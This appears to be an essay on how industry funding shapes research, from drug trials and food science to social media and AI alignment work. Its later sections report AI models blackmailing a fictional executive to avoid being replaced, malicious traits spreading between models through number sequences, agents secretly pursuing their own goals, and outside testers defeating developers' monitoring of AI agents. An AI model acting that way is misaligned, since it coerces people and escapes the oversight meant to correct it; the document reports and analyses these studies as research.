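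Holman and Bruner also added a public funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, which supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. This made the bias worse. For example, a researcher who would have run 60 trials alone reaches 80 with company money and qualifies for public money too, while a researcher who runs 70 without company money does not qualify. The public funder helped only when it ignored the trials that the company had paid for. A philanthropist who chooses alignment researchers by their publication records could make the same mistake by rewarding work that a developer's money made possible.

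### What the model assumes

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start which way each researcher's method leans. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that nobody could know this, not even the researchers themselves. They suspected that this assumption was responsible for the result, so they built a simulation without it. There, the company starts out not knowing how the methods lean, funds some of 100 scientists and becomes more likely to fund those whose findings it likes. To their surprise, the company still shaped the field by choosing whom to fund, and its influence was greatest when the scientists' methods were most diverse.

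They then added a funder that picked scientists at random. The company could still pull the field towards the wrong conclusion, but this required more variation in methods than before. This is some evidence for awarding grants by lottery, although Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say only that it is worth exploring. In their simulation, both funders can pay as many scientists as they like and scientists without funding produce nothing, so a small lottery competing with a rich industry would presumably do less good.

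They also doubt that a public funder could follow Holman and Bruner's recommendation to ignore company-funded work, because the funder would have to know which work that was. Researchers often fail to disclose who paid them.

Both models share a weakness: their researchers accept each other's numbers at face value and never argue that one test is worse than another. Real scientists do argue about methods, and in cardiology someone eventually ran the better test. Many of the researchers whom the drug companies had funded helped lead that trial. So selection seems to have delayed the discovery rather than prevented it, though many patients died in the meantime. The models show that selection can bias an honest field under plausible conditions, but not how often this happens or how large the bias usually is.

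### A worked example

Suppose that a product causes some harm, and that 100 researchers each do one study of it. Half use a sensitive test that detects the harm 80% of the time, and the other half use a weak test that detects it 20% of the time. The sensitive test finds the harm in 40 studies and the weak test finds it in 10, so 50 of the 100 studies report it.

Now the manufacturer pays the researchers with the weak test enough to triple their output to 150 studies, and they find the harm in 30 of them. With the 40 findings from the sensitive test, that makes 70 of 200 studies. The share that find harm has fallen from half to 35%, though nobody has changed a method or a result.

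Newcomers then make the effect larger. Suppose all 100 researchers retire and their replacements copy each method in proportion to how many studies used it. Of the 200 studies, 150 used the weak test, so 75 of the newcomers learn it. If the company keeps tripling the output of everyone who uses the weak test, the field develops as follows.

| Stage | Researchers with the sensitive test | Researchers with the weak test | Studies | Studies that find the harm |
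|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Funding begins | 50 | 50 | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| One generation later | 25 | 75 | 250 | 65 (26%) |
| Two generations later | 10 | 90 | 280 | 62 (22%) |

If every newcomer copied the larger group, the sensitive test would disappear after one generation, and only 20% of studies would find the harm.

The damage would persist after the funding ended. If the company stopped paying after one generation, 25 researchers would still use the sensitive test and 75 the weak one, and 35% of their studies would find the harm. Newcomers would keep copying the two groups in those proportions, so nothing in the process would raise that share back to 50%.

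The company's money has given the public more evidence, raising the number of studies that find the harm from 50 to 70, but people who simply count studies, as many journalists and officials do, would be misled. Anyone who sorted the studies by method would see the harm clearly, since the sensitive test still finds it 80% of the time. Sorting helps only if people know which test is better, though, and in the case of the heart drugs the experts disagreed about that.

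The company can also choose which studies to publicise. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) argues that selective sharing and industrial selection strengthen each other. In the example, the number of reassuring studies rises from 50 to 130 as soon as the funding begins. All 130 are honest work, and the company can send as many of them as it likes to regulators without mentioning the 70 studies that are not reassuring.

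### Funding sound research on other causes

A company can also fund and promote accurate research on other causes of a harm that its product contributes to, a practice O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) examine in *Industrial Distraction*. Coca-Cola, for instance, paid for research on exercise and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and other causes of lung disease. Exercise does affect health and asbestos does cause cancer, so checking these studies for errors would not reveal that they shift attention away from the companies' products.

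O'Connor and Freeborn use probabilities to show how true findings can lower someone's belief in another true claim, even when that person reasons correctly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks cause obesity to rise, and a 40% chance that inactivity does. If the reader learns that obesity has risen, they should raise these figures to about 77% and 52%, since something must explain the rise. If they then become certain that inactivity is a cause, they should lower the figure for sugary drinks to about 63%, because there is less left to explain.

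O'Connor and Freeborn argue that true information can mislead even a reader who reasons well, because the company has chosen what the reader sees. For example, a reader who hears a lot about exercise and very little about sugar can underestimate the effects of sugar. This seems right, but it means the harm depends on what else people read. Research on exercise would mislead far fewer people if other funders paid for equally prominent research on sugar.

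Alice Fabbri, a public health researcher, has tried to measure how company funding affects the choice of research topics. Fabbri's team searched the websites of ten of the largest food and drink companies for university research they had funded. Only Coca-Cola and Mars gave enough detail to trace the research. Their 37 projects led to 204 publications, 83 of them (41%) about physical activity. Another 45 were about single nutrients, which a company can add to a product or remove from it. Just five were about food groups and four about overall diets.

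Mars and Coca-Cola each seem to have funded research on topics that suited their products. Mars wanted to show that a substance in cocoa is good for people, and 23 of the 24 papers it funded through its cocoa research centre were about nutrients. The other was about physical activity. Coca-Cola had to contend with evidence that its drinks make people fat, and 82 of the 180 papers it funded, or 46%, were about physical activity.

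Only 47 of the 204 papers studied something that the sponsor sold. Of those, 33 reached conclusions that favoured the product and two reached conclusions that did not. So the usual check for sponsorship bias could not have been applied to more than three quarters of this research.

Fabbri's figures don't compare Coca-Cola with other funders, so they can't show how much exercise research there would have been without the company. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) did compare funders, in studies that follow large groups of people over time, and found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. But few of those studies disclosed food industry funding, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

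Fabbri's team also reviewed earlier studies of research agendas in several fields, and ten of those studies covered researchers' experiences of industry funding. The University of Sydney (2018) reports that industry funding tended to accompany a shift towards applied research with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set the agenda, and those who accepted its money tended to be more in favour. The money may have changed their opinions, or people who already approved may have been more willing to take it.

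Historians also disagree about the best-known case. In the 1960s the sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for work that drew attention to dietary fat as a cause of heart disease. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer examined the archives and concluded that there was no "sugar conspiracy", according to Columbia Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*. They argue that the industry funded mainstream scientists who did good work, and note that egg and dairy producers were funding research on the dangers of sugar in the same period. Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, whose archival work had prompted the dispute, complained in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that Johns and Oppenheimer relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

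If Johns and Oppenheimer are right, the case is evidence against a plot but not against industrial selection, which works best with respected scientists who already hold a view that helps the industry. The egg and dairy industries' funding is a better objection, because when industries with opposite interests fund research, their distractions may partly cancel out, as the statin makers' biases did.

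### Social media research

Technology companies have funded a lot of research on their own products, and Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that selection and distraction already affect this research. They observe that research by or with the companies has tended to focus on users rather than platform design. Facebook produced a study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to its algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories.

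Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't accuse the funded researchers of acting unethically, and they don't want to ban collaboration, which can give academics data they could not otherwise get. But they chose their examples to illustrate an argument, so the examples can't show how common company ties are.

In January 2026 the same four researchers published a study of 295 papers about social media from leading journals. They searched public records for disclosable ties between the authors and the industry (past funding, collaboration or employment) and checked every tie by hand. Ties existed for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%, which leaves about 85 papers with ties they did not reveal.

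These ties came mostly from a small group of scientists with long-standing relationships with the companies. Papers with industry ties also got more attention from other academics, policymakers, journalists and social media users. We would expect both patterns from Holman and Bruner's model, in which a few well-supported people become productive and influential. But they would also appear if companies preferred to work with scientists who were already successful.

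Undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' editors and reviewers. The four researchers estimate that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers.

This estimate is much less secure than the 49%. Journals usually keep reviewers' names secret, so outsiders can't count the ties paper by paper, and the estimate depends on assumptions about reviewers. About 51% of the papers had no author with a tie. If only 20% of all the papers were free of ties altogether, then about three in five of the papers by authors without ties must have had an editor or reviewer with one. If each paper had one editor and two reviewers, all equally and independently likely to have a tie, that likelihood would have to be about 27%. With three reviewers per paper, it would have to be about 21%.

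The assumption of independence is doubtful because editors look for reviewers who know the subject, so reviewers with company ties may mostly assess papers by authors who also have ties. In that case, the industry would have a connection with fewer than 80% of the papers. But public records miss consulting work, shares and gifts, so there are probably more ties than the count shows. A tie is also a weak form of contact, since a paper would count towards the 80% if one of its reviewers had once had a grant from Meta, even if that reviewer had no effect on the decision to publish.

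The four researchers then sorted the papers into five topics based on which earlier works they cited in common. Industry ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation than in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harms that the platforms cause. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics. Other scientists cited each misinformation paper only half as often, but as in the worked example, the larger number of papers made up for this, and the two topics received about the same number of citations in total.

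This study can't show that money caused the difference in topics, and the researchers say so. Company support might have changed what scientists chose to study, or the companies might have supported scientists who already studied users. Scientists' fame might also attract company money. The study covers only leading journals. It compares broad topics, so it doesn't show whether the findings within a topic favor the companies.

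The researchers disclose a few connections of their own to technology companies. One was on the team for a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Google and Meta covered accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and two belong to a university centre that has received Microsoft funding. These connections are minor, but they suggest that it is hard to study technology companies for long without any contact with them.

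### Whether merit or access could explain it

The companies could reasonably reply that they support good scientists, who publish more, get more attention and go on to become editors. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's role in research on language technology, cites a 2005 finding that academics with industry funding publish more and can study newer and more interesting topics. This is consistent with selection by merit, but also with the money itself making people more productive.

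Access to data could also explain the difference in topics. Outside researchers can often observe what users post and share, but platforms have restricted their data and rarely let outsiders examine an algorithm. Scientists who work with a company might therefore study users because the company gives them data on users. The company would still be influencing the field, but by deciding what data to share rather than by choosing scientists for their opinions.

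A single count of papers can't separate these explanations, because they all predict that scientists with company ties will be prominent and will study certain topics. Records of what the same scientists did before and after their first company grant would make it much easier to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Before the first grant | After the first grant |
|---|---|---|
| The company selects by topic or method | Future grantees already favour topics or methods that suit the company | They keep the same interests and publish more |
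| The company selects by merit | Future grantees do better work than others but have the same range of interests | They keep the same interests and may publish more |
| The company offers useful data | Future grantees have the same range of interests as others | They move towards subjects that the data cover |
| Grantees want to please the company | Future grantees have the same range of interests as others | They avoid unwelcome subjects, including those that need no company data |

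More than one explanation may be true, so applications would be useful evidence too. If a company selects purely by merit, two proposals that independent experts rate equally should have the same chance of a grant, whether or not their likely findings would please the company. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in talent, so any later difference in their output or topics would probably be due to the grant. Renewal records would show whether companies drop people after unwelcome findings, as the drug companies dropped Winkle.

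Most of the evidence about whether funders favour some kinds of research is in their own files, and outsiders usually see only which applicants succeeded. The AI Safety Fund's announcement of its December 2025 grants, for instance, named only the successful applicants. If the fund also published the topics and reviewers' scores of the proposals it rejected, with the names removed, anyone could check whether it had favoured some kinds of alignment research over others of equal quality.

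## What developer-funded alignment research covers and leaves out

### The comparison with tobacco

Studies of company influence on AI research have mostly used public records, such as professors' CVs, published papers and lists of grants. An early example, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert search for scientists who might testify on its behalf. The paper argues that tobacco companies funded universities to look socially responsible, influence the universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions and find academics who might be useful to them. It then looks for similar behaviour among technology companies.

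Some of the parallels between tobacco and technology funding are close. In 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted of spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 papers, though most of the money had gone to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Google has publicised how many papers it releases on responsible AI, more than 200 in 2020. But similar behaviour doesn't prove similar intentions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't show that technology companies mean to influence academics, since in tobacco's case the proof came from lawsuits. They also admit choosing the comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research.

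The most cited evidence in "The Grey Hoodie Project" is a count of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose direct funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Including student funding and past jobs, even internships, raised the share to 84%. Among professors who had written at least one recent paper on AI ethics, this broader share was 97% (32 of 33).

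The 97% figure may be too high because it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%. The count also makes no distinction between a professor who once did a summer internship and one whose laboratory depends on Google. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than AI professors in general to have had direct company funding (58% in both groups), so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers broadly, with no special effort to reach ethicists. The data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

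A newer study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), examined funding paper by paper, using the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are far below 52% because a professor who once had a Google grant may write dozens of papers without company money.

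These counts are also a lower bound, and the true share could be much higher. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Neither count of AI researchers measures how the money affected their work, and we can't assess that without knowing what the research is about.

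### What companies publish themselves

A company's own papers are a good guide to what it wants to know. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. All 80 were about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Four subjects accounted for 69 of them:

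- using human feedback to train models (31 papers)
- interpretability, or working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations (19)
- robustness, or making models behave acceptably when they meet unusual inputs or deliberate attacks (10)
- safety evaluations, or tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies (9)

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether research on each subject would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful.

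Only one of the 80 papers was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or otherwise misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, much as biologists study disease in mice. This work doesn't improve a product, and it could alarm the public or encourage regulators. It could also create legal trouble, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if the company already knew how its product could fail.

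Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Multi-agent safety concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. Safety by design is the search for new kinds of AI whose safety could be proved mathematically or would follow from how they work. Current models come with no such assurance, so developers test them for dangerous behaviour, which the tests may miss.

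Eighty papers is a small sample, and one company can skew it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and that focus may reflect its founders' interests more than any commercial incentive. The sample also excludes unpublished work, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep some robustness research private, since it could help attackers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false answers. About 4% of the companies' papers matched, and 6% of the universities'. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which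 have nothing to do with safety, so they don't show how much of the companies' safety research covers these topics. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

The gap between 4% and 6% is small, but companies and universities differed in which topics they emphasized. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which covers made-up facts and coding errors. Without that topic, the shares are roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. After Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers, companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while universities had 53 on each. This is what we would expect if companies mainly study the faults that annoy their customers.

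Universities neglect some of the same subjects as developers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of putting unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. They think this philosophy spread from company laboratories to some university centres.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found much the same gap in *Brainrot*. They searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on how chatbots affect people's thinking and mental health, and found 10 papers among about 18,000 from 2025. Only two papers covered addiction, and none covered deskilling, the loss of skills when people let a machine do the work. The companies' technical documents contained little on these subjects either.

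Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for this: legal requirements, commercial incentives, how easy a harm is to detect, how easy it is to publish research on it, and the industry's influence over academic research. They concede that the list is based largely on their perceptions. The commercial explanation seems especially plausible for addiction, because a chatbot that encourages people to log off will get less use. But addiction is also hard to study, since researchers have to follow people over many conversations, whereas they can spot an offensive answer at once.

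The largest recent count, in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva reports that safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% over that time. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. The definitions partly explain the gap between 11% and 78%. Each paper could belong to only one category, and ethics was defined as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about such harms would usually count as ethics.

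These counts show what companies study and what the field as a whole neglects. None of them separates outside researchers with developer funding from those without it, so they don't show whether a grant changes what a researcher works on.

### What developers pay outsiders to study

Grant and fellowship topics are more direct evidence. The table sorts the 11 projects that the Frontier Model Forum announced for the AI Safety Fund in December 2025 and the research areas that Anthropic and OpenAI listed in their 2026 calls for fellows.

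| Subject | AI Safety Fund projects | Anthropic fellowship | OpenAI fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including tests for dangerous abilities | 7 | In past projects | Listed |
| Robustness to attack | 1 | Listed | Listed |
| Monitoring and oversight of AI systems | 2 | Listed | Listed |
| How groups of AI systems behave | 1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Interpretability | 0 | Listed | Not listed |
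| Model organisms | 0 | Listed | Not listed |
| Ethics, privacy or the welfare of AI systems | 0 | AI welfare | Ethics and privacy |
| Alternatives to current ways of building AI | 0 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Slowing development, company conduct or legal liability | 0 | Not listed | Not listed |

The fund's projects are mostly about misuse. The University of Illinois, for example, is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Two projects are about monitoring and oversight. Apollo Research aims to catch AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on supervising networks of AI systems.

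This sorting is only suggestive because it relies on project titles, and someone else could reasonably move two or three projects to another row. The companies presented their lists as examples, so a fellow might well work on something else. The fund had also asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so the mix reflects what it requested at least as much as what its reviewers preferred. Several of the fund's original backers were philanthropists, who may have wanted the same things.

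Even so, the table offers a rough check on the forecast by Delaney and colleagues, which was only moderately accurate. Anthropic now recruits fellows to work on model organisms, although Delaney and colleagues had said it might continue that work because its researchers had pioneered the idea. Two of the fund's 11 projects concern groups of AI systems, the one on supervising networks and a University of Toronto study of how such systems use sanctions to regulate each other. So developers are paying outsiders to study two of the three subjects that companies had seemed likely to neglect.

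Safety by design, the third, does not appear in the table. Its absence from developers' programmes is weak evidence of bias, because informed people disagree about how promising the whole area is. Self-interest could explain the absence, since a developer that has invested heavily in current methods has little reason to pay for research that might make them obsolete, but people with no such investment have doubts too. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that long advocated one approach of this kind, has moved away from it because it became pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The UK government's research agency ARIA was more hopeful about a different approach and committed £59 million to it.

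The absence of research on slowing AI development, companies' conduct or their legal liability is also hard to interpret. These are technical programmes, and a foundation's technical programme might leave out the same subjects. Still, a developer would be unlikely to pay for a study of whether it had kept its own safety promises. If developers supply a large share of the money for safety research, such studies will be scarce unless someone else funds them.

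### Findings that embarrass the funder

Developers can reply that they publish, and pay others to publish, findings that are bad for their public image. Two pieces of research from 2025 support this reply.

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" tested whether AI agents would act against the organisation they worked for. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the agent with another AI system. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the plan. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. iAfrica reports that the researchers left OpenAI's o3 out of the main results because it misunderstood the set-up. In an adjusted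 version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs.

Anthropic reported that its own model tied for the worst result and that a competitor's model did far better in a similar test. The rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because the scenarios were fictional and the researchers had closed off the ethical options, as Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* explains. Anthropic said it would release its methods so that others could try to replicate the results.

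The study was mainly Anthropic's own research, so it is better evidence of what the company will publish than of how its funding affects outside researchers. VentureBeat describes one collaborator, the PhD student Aengus Lynch, as an external researcher, but Anthropic does not list the study among the examples of fellows' work in its call for applicants.

Research on "subliminal learning" is a better test because it did come out of the fellowship. The Decoder credits it to a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program and other institutions. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls. They had the teacher write number sequences with no reference to owls, then trained a second model, the student, on them. The student often developed the same preference.

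The team then repeated the experiment with teachers that gave malicious answers. Scientific American reports that the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. This could affect the whole industry, because developers often train models on text written by other models, and a filter for harmful content might not catch a trait that spreads this way.

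Other researchers have since challenged the finding. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. These researchers could test this on openly available models but not on OpenAI's models, where the fellows' team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Whoever is right, outside researchers were free to check the Anthropic-funded finding except where OpenAI's secrecy prevented it.

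### Whether bad news costs developers anything

A sceptic could reply that a finding about all models does little commercial harm to any single company. If every chatbot will blackmail people, customers have no reason to switch to a rival, and the developer that published the study looks conscientious.

If this is right, we would expect developers to publish freely about faults they share with their rivals and keep quiet about faults that are theirs alone. Anthropic's behaviour in 2025 only partly fits. A month before the larger study, the company disclosed the blackmail problem in a safety report that covered only Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, adds that Anthropic admitted in the report that early versions of the model had complied with dangerous requests, a problem it said it had since mitigated. So Anthropic was willing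 to publish embarrassing news about its own product at launch.

However, the larger study embarrassed other developers as well as Anthropic. Nolan's article about it for the same magazine was titled *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The subliminal learning results fit the sceptic's reply better, because the most reliable evidence came from OpenAI's models and the problem could affect any developer.

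Researchers could test this reply properly by collecting several years of developers' safety publications and recording, for each finding, whether it concerned one company's models or everyone's, and whether the publishing company did better or worse than its rivals. A developer that published only comparisons it won would deserve suspicion. But outsiders can't see the studies that a developer decided not to publish, so researchers would also need leaks, court documents or a register of planned studies.

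The other reply is that alarming findings may not embarrass the company that funded them, because they work as advertising. A model that can devise a blackmail plot sounds clever, and a company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors and customers that it is powerful.

Delaney and colleagues saw the opposite incentive, because they expected work on deliberately misaligned models to alarm the public and invite regulation. Both effects could be real but involve different people. For example, a story about a scheming chatbot might attract an investor but worry a hospital considering buying the chatbot.

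If developers use risk findings as advertising, they should promote the ones that make models look powerful, such as deception and hacking, and play down those that make models look useless or disreputable, such as bad medical advice or addiction. Companies have published few papers on misinformation, medicine and addiction, which fits this prediction. But they have published a relatively large amount on made-up facts and coding errors, which doesn't fit, because those faults make a model look stupid. Subliminal learning is also a poor advertisement, since a model that picks up a love of owls from a list of numbers seems more contaminated than intelligent.

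An experiment could measure the advertising effect directly. Researchers could show one group of business customers or investors a real safety finding, show a similar group a neutral article about the same model, and ask both groups how much they would pay for the model or invest in its maker. They could also compare how much effort companies put into publicising different kinds of findings, for example by counting press releases and interviews.

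Without such tests, critics can too easily dismiss alarming findings as advertising. If they also treat reassuring findings as evidence of bias, no result could ever count in the developer's favour. A study that works as advertising may still be accurate. Other researchers can rerun the blackmail scenarios to check the reported rates, whatever effect those rates had on Anthropic's sales.

### Results, topics and policy conclusions

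Critics of developer funding tend not to distinguish between three claims: that the money distorts results, that it skews the choice of topics, and that it softens what researchers say about policy. The evidence for each is quite different.

Direct evidence that developers' money distorts the results of outside alignment research is very weak. None of the studies described here compares funded and unfunded researchers' results on the same models, as Oostrom did for trials of the same drugs. The nearest evidence concerns technology companies' own research. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers.

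Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe what looks like a double standard at Meta. In one study of its platform's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and outside academics estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong was 1.5%, or 7.6% after correcting for the many outcomes tested. They treated the result as not significant, although 7.6% is below the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

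This illustrates how much room researchers have in analysing their data, but it isn't strong evidence of bias. Correcting for many tests is normal practice, so the election study was probably the better one. The teams may simply have had different habits. The record of drug research is a better reason to expect some distortion. Anthropic's embarrassing papers don't rule distortion out, because sponsored drug trials often produced unfavourable results too.

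The evidence on which topics get studied is stronger, at least for companies' own research. Delaney et al. and Strauss et al. used different methods, and both found that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release. The evidence that developer funding shifts outside researchers towards these topics is much weaker and consists mostly of short lists of projects and priorities.

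University research has similar gaps, including addiction and misinformation, but universities are not a clean comparison group for judging whether company funding causes them. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, three of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample, are also three of the four where Abdalla and Abdalla found many professors with company funding. That money may have helped create the same gaps there, or academics may neglect these subjects for their own reasons. A better comparison would be between researchers with and without developer funding in the same department.

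The evidence on policy is mostly anecdotal. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article by 17 researchers who wanted policymakers to have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Five of the authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

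The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the case doesn't show that the ties changed their conclusion. Casper and colleagues identify no such ties for the other 12 authors, who made the same argument. A senior job or a stake in a company is also a much stronger interest than a research grant or a four-month fellowship. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI had at least one author with past financial ties to a large technology company, but they did not compare what the papers recommended.

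Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking suggests a better test. Researchers could collect policy papers that draw on much the same evidence about AI risks, and ask readers who don't know who wrote them to rate how strongly each favours regulation. They could then check whether developer funding predicts the ratings. They would also have to record which policies each developer supports, because a rule that hurts one developer might suit another.

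## Influence through access, publication and jobs

A researcher who takes no money from developers may still need things that only developers can supply. Outsiders need a company's permission to test a model before its release or to read the records of what it did on the company's own computers. The company can set conditions, such as a right to review the researcher's report. The researcher may also hope for a job at a developer.

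### Access by permission

METR shows how these influences work without developer funding. It is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is also a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews claims about their safety. METR is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the founding money of the AI Safety Fund.

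METR accepts free use of developers' models, which a strict critic would call a donation in kind. Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and METR describes the free tokens it receives as "significant". They are probably the least worrying part of the arrangement, though, because METR has $71 million and could buy a great many tokens at the public price if the gifts stopped.

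According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators of an AI agent's misbehaviour should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, reconstruct what happened from complete transcripts, and interview staff. Only the developer can grant most of this access, and METR cannot buy a company's internal records or a model that isn't for sale.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement, and they covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR could pay to test any developer's released models, so the absence of other companies may partly reflect its own priorities, but it needs the developer's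 permission to test a model before release.

The terms of access were very restrictive at first. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, and later asked people not to call this an audit. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the models' release. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 safety document that the testers never had the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). Both limits matter because a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed after a little more training. The final version could also handle longer texts, which OpenAI acknowledged was relevant to what had limited the earlier versions.

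Developers have since given METR much more access. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says that greater access to GPT-5 allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 for what it describes as open-ended testing using their own methods. In 2026 two developers also gave access to internal systems. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses, and METR published an account of each.

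In return, METR keeps a lot secret. Its confidentiality policy, outlined in February 2026, covers unreleased models, relations with developers, policy work and funding. Staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the people who work on it may know which company made it. METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, since that helps outsiders guess what it does have.

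The policy also limits what staff can say publicly about developers. They may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. But they should rely only on public information and avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, except in official communications.

These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds other people's secrets, because a developer that feared leaks would share less. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But under the rules, some of the best-informed outsiders can't speak freely about the companies. If a journalist asks whether a company's safety claims are true, a METR researcher who has seen private evidence has to answer from the public evidence alone.

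*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about the money behind safety research, argues that METR's financial independence only shifted the problem, because METR could lose future access if its findings are critical. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of it happening. Anthropic let METR review several more of its risk reports after METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

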